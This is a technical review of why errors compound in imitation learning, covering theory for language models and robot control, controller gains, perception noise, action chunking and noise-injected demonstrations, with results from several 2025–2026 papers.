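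The theorem's weakest assumption is that the policy class contains the expert. The expert in the Mario experiment had full access to the game's internal state, while the learner used simple linear rules on screen features, so the class very likely did not contain it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt DAgger's advantage there. If the best available policy has some fixed error per step, behaviour cloning with a loss that counts mistakes can again lose an amount of order $H^2$ times that error. With logarithmic loss, imperfect training adds at most a constant times $R$ times the excess loss per run. I think this bound helps less than it seems to, because if the excess per step is fixed, the excess per run still grows with the length of the run.

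Foster and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon using clones with the same network architecture as the expert. In the Atari game BeamRider, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the expert's reward to 1. The lost reward fell slightly as runs got longer. But in a task where a small Transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, the lost reward grew with the horizon. They attribute this to the task itself becoming harder, because the expert network's weights also grew with the horizon. However, weight size is only a rough measure of how hard a policy is to learn.

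### Tokens as actions

Language models fit this setting closely. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the environment appends that token to the state. The expert is the process that produced the training text. Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss. A Transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a grader scores only the finished answer, the total reward is at most 1, regardless of the answer's length.

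Errors can still compound. Suppose the correct text is one letter repeated 100 times, and the model copies the previous letter except that, with probability 0.001 at each step, it switches to another letter or back again. It makes 0.1 mistakes on average when given the correct previous letter each time, but about 4.7 when given its own output, because a wrong letter then persists until the next switch. Ross and colleagues found a smaller effect in a program that read handwritten words letter by letter. The program recognised 83.6% of characters when trained with the correct previous letter as an input, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gap was probably small because the previous letter was only a small part of the input, whereas a language model's own words can make up most of its input.

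The theorem does not match this case exactly, because a prompt usually has many good continuations, so the expert's choices are random. The bound on $D_H^2$ still holds, but the limit on lost reward now shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the reward is at most 1 per answer, this limit still does not depend explicitly on length. If there is a reward at every token, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $H^2$, even when all steps share a rule.

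Some researchers suspect that compounding errors are a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. Foster and colleagues instead expect the cause to be difficulty in fitting the distribution of whole texts, for example because of the architecture, data or optimisation. Their theorem makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how well a real model fits that distribution.

All these arguments depend on the clone matching the expert exactly for most of a run. When actions are continuous, as with the motor commands of a robot arm, the clone's actions almost always differ slightly from the expert's, starting at the first step. The outcome then depends on whether the system shrinks or amplifies those differences.

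## Why small errors can grow exponentially in continuous control

An invented example shows how small differences between a clone's motor commands and the expert's can get out of hand. Let $x$ be a robot arm's displacement from its resting position and $u$ the motor command, with

$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+u_t.$$

With the motor off, any displacement shrinks by 10% per step. The expert starts at $x=0$ and holds the arm there with $u=0$. The recordings therefore contain only one state and one action, with no examples of how to act anywhere else.

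Suppose training produces the clone $u=0.2x+0.001$, which has an error of 0.001 in the only recorded state. When the clone runs by itself, the arm follows $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+0.001$, and after 100 steps it is off by $0.01\times(1.1^{100}-1)\approx138$. A second clone that always sends $u=0.001$ has the same error in the recorded state, but the arm settles at 0.01. The first clone does much worse because it responds to a displacement by pushing the arm further in the same direction, and the recordings don't show this behavior.

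### Incremental stability

Control theory has a precise condition under which small differences die out. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of it, exponential incremental stability. Compare two runs of the same system, one with starting state $x_1$ and actions $u_k$, the other with starting state $x_1'$ and actions $u_k'$. The system has the property if there are constants $C\ge1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two such runs,

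$$\|x_{t+1}-x_{t+1}'\|\;\le\;C\rho^t\|x_1-x_1'\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u_k'\|.$$

The first term bounds the effect of starting in a different state, and it shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ at every step. The second bounds the effect of taking different actions, and it weights recent actions most. If the actions never differ by more than $\delta$, the second term stays below $C\delta/(1-\rho)$. The arm has $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, so a constant error of 0.001 displaces it by at most 0.01, however long it runs.

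A system is open-loop stable if it satisfies this condition when $u$ is the whole action. It is closed-loop stable with a policy $\pi$ if it satisfies the condition when the action is $\pi(x)+u$, where $u$ is a disturbance. The arm is open-loop stable. It is also closed-loop stable with an expert whose action is always zero, but not with the first clone.

When the system is closed-loop stable with the clone, errors compound only mildly. Simchowitz and colleagues define on-expert error as the typical distance between the clone's and the expert's actions, summed over the run. They define execution error as the extra cost of the clone's runs over the expert's. The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the state and action do. If the clone's action changes by at most $L$ times any change in the state, the execution error is at most $C(2+L)/(1-\rho)$ times the on-expert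 error. For $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L=1$, the factor is 30 at any horizon. But the expert's runs alone may not be enough to determine whether the system is stable with the clone.

### Why the discrete results do not carry over

The $H^2$ bound and the bound for logarithmic loss need a clone that usually matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can be impossible when actions are continuous. Suppose the expert's action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, and changes by no more than that number does. The learner sees the exact action at $n$ random inputs. It can learn the function to within an error of about $1/n$, but infinitely many functions pass through the $n$ points it saw and differ in between. In the worst case, the probability that it gets the action at a new input exactly right is therefore zero, however large $n$ is.

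With $\varepsilon=1$, the $H^2\varepsilon$ bound allows a loss of $H^2$, although the total reward cannot exceed $H$. The Hellinger distance between the clone's runs and the expert's also reaches its maximum, even if they look identical. Rounding the actions to a finite grid makes exact agreement possible again, but it adds a small error to each action, and those errors can compound too.

### What the theorems say

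The main theorem applies to clones that Simchowitz and colleagues call simple. A simple policy's action depends only on the current state. Its average action is a smooth function of that state, with slope at most $L$ and second derivatives at most $M$. If it adds random noise, the noise has the same distribution in every state. Smooth deterministic policies are the standard case.

For any whole numbers $k\ge1$ and $s\ge2$, let $\varepsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$. The theorem gives a family of problems in which all systems and experts are smooth and deterministic. Each system is open-loop stable, and also closed-loop stable with its own expert. For every number of demonstrations $n$ and every horizon $H\ge2$:

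- Some algorithm has an expected on-expert error of at most $C_1\varepsilon_n$ on every problem in the family.
- Every algorithm that returns simple policies has, on at least one of the problems, an expected execution error of at least

$$C_2\min\Bigl\{1.05^H\,\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\Bigr\}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on $k$ and $s$. Since $1.05^{100}\approx131$, a horizon of 100 steps multiplies the error by about 131, up to the limit set by the second term. If $s=k$, then $\varepsilon_n=1/n$, and a task that is 100 steps longer needs about 131 times as many demonstrations to keep the first term the same. A companion theorem shows that these large errors occur with at least a constant probability, so they are not limited to a few rare runs.

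The theorem restricts the policy but not the training method, so it covers behaviour cloning, methods that infer the expert's goals, and reinforcement learning from recordings, even when the learner knows the cost function. For this reason, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes changing how robots execute actions and how people record demonstrations.

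A second lower bound covers systems that may be unstable on their own but that the expert stabilises, such as a humanoid robot that falls over unless it keeps balancing. The theorem places no restriction on the clone, which may have a memory, act at random or change its actions abruptly between nearby states. For every method that learns from expert data alone, some problem in the family gives an execution error of at least $C_2\min\{2^H\varepsilon_n,1\}$. After 20 steps, the factor $2^H$ is above a million. The proof requires $H\le\tfrac12e^{d/8}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the state, so for 20 steps the state must have at least 30 dimensions.

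The third result is positive. Suppose the expert's states are well spread at every step after the first. Roughly, this means that they have a probability density that does not change too abruptly inside some convex region, and that the expert is near the edge of the region or outside it with probability at most $\epsilon$. Suppose also that clone and expert are smooth and deterministic, that the system is closed-loop stable with the expert, and that the on-expert error is small enough. Then

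$$\text{execution error}\;\le\;c\,H\,\frac{C^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\bigl(\text{on-expert error}+\sqrt{\epsilon}\bigr),$$

where $c$ depends on the dimension and on the policies' size, slope and curvature. Plain behaviour cloning then suffices, and the system need not be stable by itself.

Spread in the expert's recorded states helps because the on-expert error then also measures how the clone reacts to displacements. If those states had been spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the arm example, the clone $u=0.2x+0.001$ would have had an average error of about 0.1 per step instead of 0.001, and its developer would have noticed the problem.

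The bound grows only linearly with $H$, but the constants are large. For $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $H=100$, the factor in front of the bracket is $10{,}000\,c$, and $c$ is at least 8. The total cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when the on-expert error, summed over the run, is below about 0.001. The theorem shows that spread removes exponential growth, but it does not give a guarantee that is useful in practice.

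### Two systems that the data cannot tell apart

The proof of the main theorem starts from two small systems, each with its own expert. The state has two parts, $p$ and $q$, and the policy can act on both. The table gives the equations for $\mu=1/4$, where $\mu$ is the construction's free parameter and $p'$ and $q'$ are the values of $p$ and $q$ at the next step.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
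| System, $p'$ | $1.25p+0.375q+u_1$ | $-0.9375p+0.375q+u_1$ |
| System, $q'$ | $-0.375p+0.5q+u_2$ | $0.5q+u_2$ |
| Expert, $u_1$ | $-1.25p-0.375q$ | $0.9375p-0.375q$ |
| Expert, $u_2$ | $0.375p$ | $0$ |

Both systems are open-loop stable. Each expert brings $p$ to zero in one step and halves $q$. The demonstrations start with $p=0$, so $p$ stays at zero, $q$ halves at every step, and both experts send $u_1=-0.375q$ and $u_2=0$. The two sets of recordings are therefore identical.

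A clone that imitates well must also send $u_1\approx-0.375q$ when $p=0$. If it is smooth, its first command near the origin is roughly $u_1=ap-0.375q$, where the recordings don't determine $a$. Each step then multiplies $p$ by $1.25+a$ in the first system and by $-0.9375+a$ in the second. So $p$ shrinks in the first system only if $a$ is between −2.25 and −0.25, and in the second only if $a$ is between −0.0625 and 1.9375. These ranges don't overlap, and the best compromise, $a\approx-0.156$, makes $|p|$ grow by about 9% per step in both systems.

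Sending no command would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert. In the first system, $q$ keeps $p$ bounded when there is no command. Once the clone cancels the term $0.375q$, as the expert does, $p$ grows by 25% per step unless the clone also applies a correction to counteract $p$. The same correction would destabilise the second system.

An error in $p$ must exist before it can grow, but a learner could copy these linear experts perfectly. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the demonstrations in another region, where the expert's first action follows a complicated function that the learner can estimate only to within about $\varepsilon_n$. After one step, $p$ is off by about $\varepsilon_n$, and this error then grows. A clone could prevent the growth by acting differently from the expert on the recorded states, but a smooth clone would then have an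 error of order $1/(ML^2)$, the second term in the theorem.

### How much depends on the premises

The argument depends on the learner not knowing the system. A learner that knew the system could restrict itself to clones that are stable with it, although the search might take a great deal of computation. Robot developers usually know part of the system. They may know the arm's mechanics well but not the friction of a particular plate on a particular counter.

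The theorem's guarantee also depends on smoothness. For $L=M=10$, its second term is 1/1000, so it guarantees only a little damage, however long the task. A neural network can have much steeper slopes than that. Such networks are not necessarily safe, but the theorem implies little about them.

Simchowitz and colleagues show what each restriction contributes with a one-dimensional system, $x_{t+1}=\pm\rho x_t+u_t$, whose sign the learner does not know. Take $\rho=1.1$. Near zero, a smooth deterministic policy without memory is roughly $u=kx$, which multiplies $x$ by $1.1+k$ or by $-1.1+k$. One of these has a size of at least 1.1. Several other policies succeed:

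- A policy that alternates between $u=-1.1x$ and $u=1.1x$ brings $x$ to exactly zero within two steps, because one of the two commands must be right.
- A policy with memory can work out the sign from the effect of its first action.
- A policy that picks one of the two commands by coin toss halves the chance that $x$ is still nonzero at each step.
- A deterministic policy can switch between the two commands in narrower and narrower bands around zero, which makes it extremely jagged.

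These policies show that the main theorem's construction depends on all three restrictions, although they are impractical and solve a purpose-built problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker result for smooth policies whose randomness varies with the state. Under a measure that gives extra weight to bad runs, error either grows exponentially with the horizon or falls more slowly than the on-expert error as demonstrations accumulate.

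The main caveat is that these are worst cases. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for smooth clones in stable systems, but it doesn't show how many real tasks resemble the two pairs. The construction also needs demonstrations in which $p$ stays at zero. Human demonstrators wobble, so their demonstrations probably contain some of the missing information.

### Cloning, diffusion and chunking in simulation

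Simchowitz and colleagues also tested standard methods on a four-dimensional version of the hard system with a slightly milder instability ($\mu=1/8$). They gave each method 8,192 demonstrations and ran the learned policies for up to 32 steps from 16 starting states, with five training seeds. They scored each policy by its largest deviation in the direction of $p$, where the expert stays at zero.

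Errors compounded strongly in plain cloning with a squared-error loss. As training went on, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell, but it performed worse in rollouts. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would therefore have meant choosing a bad policy.

A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually refining random noise, did better. Its randomness can vary with the state, so it need not be simple in the theorem's sense. Diffusion policies that used action chunking, predicting four or eight actions and executing them all before taking a new observation, did better still, and their errors did not grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the system's open-loop stability during each chunk.

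Random commands beat every learned policy over the longer runs. They caused larger errors at first, but because the system is stable on its own, those errors did not accumulate. Random commands are useless for a real task, but they did well here because the metric counted only deviations that the learned policies amplified.

The comparison agrees with the theory, but the system was designed to make plain cloning fail, and the diffusion and cloning networks also differed in architecture and training settings. The comparison does not measure how large the differences would be on an ordinary manipulation task.

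### Controller gains

On many robots, the policy does not set the motor forces directly. It sends a target position for each joint, and a controller computes the force

$$\tau=K_p(\text{target}-\text{position})-K_d\times\text{velocity},$$

plus a correction for gravity. The gain $K_p$ is the stiffness, which determines how hard the joint pulls towards its target, and $K_d$ is the damping. Engineers can change both, and with them the system that the clone has to control.

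Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, measured how the gains affect behaviour cloning in six simulated tasks. Separate demonstrations for each pair of gains would have differed in other ways too, so they recorded one set of forces and calculated the targets that would reproduce the same motion with each pair. The states in the training data were therefore nearly identical, and only the action labels differed. They ran each resulting policy 100 times.

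Low stiffness and high damping worked best in all six tasks. Policies with these gains succeeded at stacking blocks 85.1% of the time, compared with 39.0% for other gains. The rates were 70.1% and 45.6% for opening a dishwasher, and 12.7% and 6.9% for unloading a dish rack. However, these policies had a higher validation loss than those trained with stiff gains. Bronars and colleagues also replayed fixed sequences of targets with random errors added, to separate the controller's effect from the policy's. The soft, well-damped controllers kept a high success rate, while the stiff ones failed completely.

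A calculation for a single joint explains why. An error in the target enters the motion as a force proportional to $K_p$, and damping drains the resulting energy at a rate proportional to $K_d$. If the policy's errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the position error settles at a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2K_p}{2K_d}.$$

Halving the stiffness and doubling the damping cuts this variance to a quarter.

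*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) extends the calculation to the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, where failure means straying too far from the expert's path. The upper bound on this probability depends on the validation loss (plus a margin for generalisation) multiplied by an amplification factor that the controller's gains determine. Seo first simulated a single mass 50,000 times per setting, with the same random errors in the targets each time. He then trained neural networks to pick up a can and place it in a bin, with three seeds per setting.

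| Stiffness and damping | Failures, single mass | Validation loss, can task | Failures, can task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stiffness, high damping | 1% | 0.679 | 0% |
| High stiffness, high damping | 26% | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Low stiffness, low damping | 22% | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| High stiffness, low damping | 75% | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The setting with the lowest validation loss failed most often. The exact failure rates in the can task depend on the chosen error limit, which lay between the average peak errors of the two worst settings. However, the ranking is the same by average peak error, which doesn't depend on the limit.

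This evidence supports the claim that on-expert error alone can't predict execution error, but it is weaker evidence for exponential growth. Seo's theory linearises the motion around the expert's path and assumes that the policy's errors are independent from step to step. In the arm example, independent errors are harmless, and the damage comes from a clone whose error grows with the displacement. Bronars and colleagues did not test how failure depends on the length of the task.

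Their experiments on transfer from simulation to a real arm come closer to the instability in the theorems. They trained policies by reinforcement learning in simulators matched to each gain setting. Stiff, highly damped controllers were the easiest to model accurately but had the largest gap between simulated and real runs, mostly because the arm oscillated rapidly. The same controllers were stable under smooth commands, so the oscillation arose only when the policy was reacting to the arm's motion. Across all gain settings, reducing the command rate from 100 to 10 per second cut the share of runs that oscillated from 21.8% to 5.0%.

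Soft gains do not seem to make demonstrations harder to record. In 1,297 box-pushing trials, 12 operators did about as well or better with low stiffness and high damping, once they had adjusted how their hand movements translated into commands. Bronars and colleagues also collected 100 demonstrations on a real arm for each of four gain settings and trained a policy on each set. The soft, well-damped setting again gave the highest success rate. In large public robot datasets, however, the arms follow their commands very closely, which suggests that stiff gains are the usual choice.

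### Noisy perception

Errors can also come from the robot's estimates of object positions. Developers often add noise to these positions in the training data so that the policy learns not to rely on them too heavily. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) tested whether this protection lasts once the policy runs by itself. The tests used two simulated tasks, placing a can and fitting a nut on a peg, with 200 human demonstrations for each.

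Demonstrators steer towards the object, so the position of the arm in the recordings gives away roughly where the object is. A policy trained on noisy readings learns to combine this clue with the reading. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the clue has error variance $V$, an offset in the reading should shift the policy's estimate of the object's position by a fraction

$$\alpha=\frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

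of that offset. The diffusion policies behaved as if the clue were accurate to about 7 mm. With 12 mm of noise, $\alpha$ is then about 0.25, so a reading that is off by 10 mm should shift the estimate by only 2.5 mm. Malili measured $V$ at one noise level and predicted $\alpha$ in ten further cases, with an average error of 0.025.

Malili measured $\alpha$ on states from the demonstrations, where a person who knew the object's true position had moved the arm. In use, the policy moves the arm itself. If every reading of the object's position is off by 10 mm, the policy steers the arm towards the wrong place. Until the gripper touches something, the policy's inputs, including the arm's position, are the same as if the object really were where the readings put it. In all 15 policies that passed his preset checks, the aim shifted by more than $\alpha$ predicts, and in 8 of them it shifted by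 all or nearly all of the offset.

Training noise also lowered success rates when the readings were perfect. Diffusion policies for the can task succeeded in 100% of runs without training noise, 88% with 6 mm, 65% with 12 mm and 22% with 24 mm. Malili then trained policies at two new noise levels and predicted their success rates from $\alpha$ before running them. The predictions were 76.0% and 40.2%, and the actual rates were 75.8% and 37.5%. The amount of training noise predicts success equally well, so the test does not show that a low $\alpha$ causes the failures. The experiments used only simulated Gaussian noise on object coordinates, with two seeds per setting, and Malili did not test policies that work from camera images.

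The errors here did not grow exponentially. A 10 mm offset in the reading caused an aiming error of at most about 10 mm. But a policy that largely ignored a wrong reading when tested on the expert's data followed that reading much more closely when it ran by itself, and no test on recorded states would have revealed this.

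## Action chunking and noisy demonstrations as remedies

The lower bounds in the last section depend on conditions that robot developers often break. One bound applies to smooth policies that observe the state before every action, but many robots use action chunking, which means they take several actions between observations. The other applies to learners that see only the expert's ordinary runs, but some developers deliberately disturb the expert while recording. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, by Thomas Zhang and colleagues, proves that each practice, under its own assumptions, can prevent errors from compounding exponentially.

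### Chunks in a system that is stable by itself

The guarantee for chunking requires open-loop stability. A cloned policy that reacts at every step can undo this stability. With chunking, the policy reacts only once per chunk, so the system has time to shrink any displacement in between.

A simplified calculation shows how long the chunks must be. Suppose two runs are a distance $d$ apart when a chunk of $k$ actions begins. Let the stability constant $C$ be 1, and let the policy's actions differ by at most as much as the states do. If both runs received the same chunk, the distance would shrink to $\rho^k d$. The policy actually sends them slightly different chunks. This adds at most $k\rho^{k-1}d$, provided that the two planned sequences also draw together at the rate $\rho$. When the next chunk begins, the distance is therefore at most

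$$(\rho^k+k\rho^{k-1})\,d.$$

For $\rho=0.8$, the factor in brackets is 1.8 when $k=1$, which permits exponential growth. It drops below 1 at $k=13$ and is 0.3 at $k=20$. A less stable system needs longer chunks. With $\rho=0.9$, the factor does not drop below 1 until $k=35$.

The general theorem assumes that every candidate policy has a slope of at most $L$ and that $k$ exceeds the logarithm of a polynomial in $L$ and $C$, divided by $\ln(1/\rho)$. The clone's trajectory error is then at most a constant times its on-expert error, where the constant does not depend on the horizon. On-expert error is the sum of squared action errors over the expert's run. Trajectory error is the sum of squared differences between the clone's run and the expert's, in both states and actions, with each step's contribution capped at 1.

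One assumption, which is hard to check, is that each chunk the clone predicts is the sequence of actions some policy would take in a simulated system which that policy keeps stable. The simulated system need not resemble the real one, and the network need not contain an explicit simulator. But ordinary training does not enforce this condition, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to ensure it.

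The required chunk length is the number of actions executed, so a policy that predicts 20 actions and executes only the first gets no protection. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a precise assembly task from the simulated robot-arm benchmark Robomimic. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of predicted actions mattered much less. Hidden information and human habits can't explain this result, because the expert was deterministic and chose each action from the full current state.

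The policy in Tool Hang sends position commands to a low-level controller, which Zhang and colleagues say provides the open-loop stability. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking failed badly on it.

### Noise while the expert acts

Ordinary expert runs may not be enough if the system is unstable by itself, so Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations:

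1. Record half of the runs as usual.
2. In the other half, add a random disturbance of size up to $\sigma$ to each action before the robot executes it.
3. In both halves, write down the action the expert chose, without the disturbance.
4. Train an ordinary clone on all the runs.

The demonstrations for the two hard systems from the last section kept $p$ at zero, so they never showed how the expert corrects an error in $p$. If a disturbance moves $p$ to 0.1 while $q$ is zero, the first expert sends $u_1=-0.125$ and the second sends $u_1=+0.094$, so one such step is enough to tell the two experts apart.

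The theorem assumes that the system, the expert and the clone are smooth, and that the system is closed-loop stable with the expert. The noise scale $\sigma$ must also stay below a limit that depends on how smooth the system and the policies are. Then

$$\text{trajectory error}\;\le\;c\,\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{on-expert error on the mixed data},$$

so the bound grows only linearly with the horizon. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples it, because small disturbances reveal little about how the expert corrects them. Developers should therefore use as much noise as the smoothness limit allows.

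Undirected noise is enough because it enters the system through the actions, as a clone's errors do, so both push the state in the same directions. The noise also spreads the demonstrations most widely in the directions where the system amplifies errors most. In directions the noise barely reaches, the clone's errors grow little.

Steps 1 and 3 of the recipe are easy to overlook. If the developer records the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones, the clone learns from wrong labels. On HalfCheetah, disturbances of about 0.4 per motor command (on a scale from −1 to 1) were catastrophic with these labels but improved performance when the intended actions were recorded. The undisturbed runs matter because noise can shift the average path away from the expert's. For actions with many dimensions, Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which a clone trained only on disturbed runs very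 probably keeps an error of order $\sigma^4$, although one undisturbed run would have been enough to avoid it.

They also compared this recipe with DAgger and DART, two methods that collect data in several rounds. DART also adds noise to the expert's actions, but shapes it to resemble the clone's errors. On HalfCheetah, sufficiently large plain noise did about as well as either method. On Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot, plain noise was more reliable. Poor runs by early policies could hurt DAgger, and shaping the noise too aggressively could hurt DART. The Humanoid ranking is less certain because the curves have no error bars.

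Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation does not require repeated interaction with the expert, though they leave the study of its added benefit to future work. They also warn that plain noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous tasks.

### Chunks or old observations

Stability may not be the main reason why chunking works in practice. In the middle of a chunk, a robot is acting on an old observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, isolated this effect with delayed policies. A delayed policy predicts each action separately from the observation a fixed number of steps earlier, so it uses old information without committing to a sequence of actions.

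The table gives success rates in percent for diffusion policies trained to predict 20 actions from camera images. The same networks were run in different ways, and the results use the best chunk length or delay for each benchmark. LIBERO-90 consists of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and LIBERO-10 is a smaller set from the same benchmark. The last four rows are Robomimic tasks. The ensemble column shows results for several separately trained chunked networks acting together.

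| Benchmark | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays | Ensemble of chunked networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

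On LIBERO-90, a fixed delay did better than chunks. A version of the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ fine-tuned for LIBERO did as well with a delay as with chunks.

Action chunking helps partly because people pause during demonstrations. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators stopped for several steps after reaching the handle. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image cannot determine how long the pause has lasted. An image from before the pause is a better clue. Averaged over LIBERO-90, the demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. But pauses can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks where old observations most improved prediction were not consistently the ones where chunking most improved success.

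An old observation also comes from before the policy's latest mistakes. Lazzati and colleagues analyse this without assuming that the system shrinks errors. In their setting, a difference in the state or the action changes the next state by at most the same amount, and the policy's actions differ by at most as much as the states it observes. With single actions, an error can double at every step, since the old displacement remains and a wrong action of the same size adds to it. Over $H$ steps this gives growth of order $2^H$. Within a chunk of $k$ actions, each action can add the initial displacement once more, so the error grows by a factor of up to $k+1$ per chunk and

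$$(k+1)^{H/k}$$

over the run. For $H=100$, that is about $10^{30}$ for single actions, 26 billion for $k=10$ and 4 million for $k=20$. Lazzati and colleagues prove that chunked policies can really compound at this rate and that delayed policies have the same upper bound.

This result is consistent with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, since setting $\rho=1$ in the earlier factor $\rho^k+k\rho^{k-1}$ also gives $k+1$. If the system does not shrink errors on its own, no chunk length can bring the factor below 1. Chunking then greatly slows the growth but can't stop it. Both results concern worst cases. For an arm that moves almost exactly to each commanded position, Lazzati and colleagues obtain only $H^2$ growth for single actions and $H^2/k$ for chunks or delays.

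A fixed delay fell well short of chunking on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute chunking's remaining advantage to "implicit ensembling". During training, a chunked policy learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the one before it, and so on, so it contains many delayed predictors, which it uses in turn when it executes a chunk. To test this explanation, Lazzati and colleagues chose a delay at random at every step, so that the policy no longer committed to a sequence of actions but still used all the predictors. Its success rate was within 3.4 percentage points of chunking's on every benchmark in the table, and was higher on LIBERO-90.

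The comparison with an ensemble is imperfect. Ensembles usually reduce error by averaging, and averaging over delays predicted held-out human actions better than any single delay across the Robomimic tasks. But on Tool Hang, the averaged policy succeeded only 42.2% of the time, less often than the policy with a fixed delay. Switching between delays seems to help in a way that prediction error does not measure.

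Lazzati and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real robot arm with three tasks: putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread out of a toaster, and putting sushi in a cup. They recorded 50 demonstrations per task and ran each policy 50 times. Policies that used single actions did poorly. Those with a delay of five steps did better, but generally not as well as those that used chunks. Random delays did as well as chunks or better.

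These results come from robots that receive 15 to 20 commands per second. At 50 to 60 commands per second, delayed policies could not match chunking. Treating five consecutive commands as one action improved performance considerably, so some commitment to a sequence seems to matter at higher rates.

### Measuring whether errors shrink

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026), a single-author preprint, directly tests whether small errors die out in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. From a recorded state, a simulator replays the next 24 actions twice, once unchanged and once with a random error in the first action. The error is about as large as a trained policy's typical mistake. Goyal then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the two runs. The line's slope $\lambda$, averaged over eight random errors, is the rate at which the distance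 grows per step.

A state counts as stable only if the fitted line implies that the distance at least halves over the window, and as unstable only if it implies that the distance at least doubles. Over 24 steps, either one requires $|\lambda|$ to be at least 0.029. The slope must also be clearly distinguishable from zero. All other states are unresolved. The table shows the percentage of demonstration states in each category for five of the tasks, over 24 steps and over only the first 8.

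| Task | 24 steps: stable / unresolved / unstable | 8 steps: stable / unresolved / unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0 / 78.9 / 21.1 | 0.0 / 30.3 / 69.7 |
| Square | 1.5 / 70.6 / 27.9 | 1.5 / 36.1 / 62.4 |
| Tool Hang | 1.4 / 67.4 / 31.3 | 1.2 / 33.2 / 65.6 |
| Coffee | 5.5 / 76.1 / 18.4 | 5.2 / 52.8 / 42.0 |
| Open Cabinet | 1.2 / 95.6 / 3.2 | 2.3 / 23.3 / 74.4 |

In each of the twelve tasks, at most 5.5% of states were clearly stable over 24 steps. The unresolved class is large mainly because most changes were too small to pass the threshold, and only rarely because the estimate was noisy. Errors can still change in an unresolved state. The median rate for Square was 0.017 per step, so the error in a typical state grew by about half over 24 steps ($e^{0.017\times24}\approx1.5$). The state counts as unresolved because the error did not double.

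The window matters because the two runs separate quickly at first and then stay roughly the same distance apart. Part of the early separation may just reflect the time the arm takes to respond to a wrong command. If so, the 8-step figures overstate how unstable these tasks are.

The measurements don't refute Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which allows the distance to rise temporarily if the constant $C$ is large enough. But under the theorem the distance must eventually shrink, and in these tasks it mostly levelled off. This may be because many policies command movements relative to the arm's current position. If one movement is a millimetre too long, replaying the rest of the sequence leaves the arm a millimetre off. Such a system has $\rho\approx1$, which is closer to Lazzati and colleagues' setting.

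Tool Hang is the most puzzling case. Both groups found that chunking helps there, yet Goyal found few clearly stable states and the highest median growth rate of the four Robomimic tasks. Either chunking helps on Tool Hang for a reason other than stability, or the slope over 24 steps poorly measures the stability that the theorem requires.

Goyal also let trained policies choose a new action at every step after the error. Clearly stable states were even rarer, at 3 to 88 per task. In almost no states did the error grow during replay but shrink when the policy could react, so observing more often did not make these policies correct the error. Goyal suggests training them on disturbed states, as Zhang and colleagues' noise recipe does. The study followed one error at a time and did not test whether $\lambda$ predicts task success.

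### Experts who remember

If long chunks help mainly by limiting compounding error, they should become less useful once the training data cover the policy's own mistakes. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated task of attaching a leg to a table. They used HG-DAgger to add corrections to the training data and measured how success depended on the number of actions executed before the next observation. The corrections changed this relationship much less than replacing the expert did.

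Zeng and colleagues programmed memoryless experts, which chose each action from the current state alone, and compared them with experts that also used the past. In four simulated tasks, policies imitating these experts saw the two most recent frames, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them. With memoryless experts, success tended to fall as the executed chunk got longer, and executing one action at a time was best. The researchers conclude that long chunks mostly compensate for policies that see too little of the past to imitate an expert that remembers it. When they gave policies a long enough history, executing single actions again worked best.

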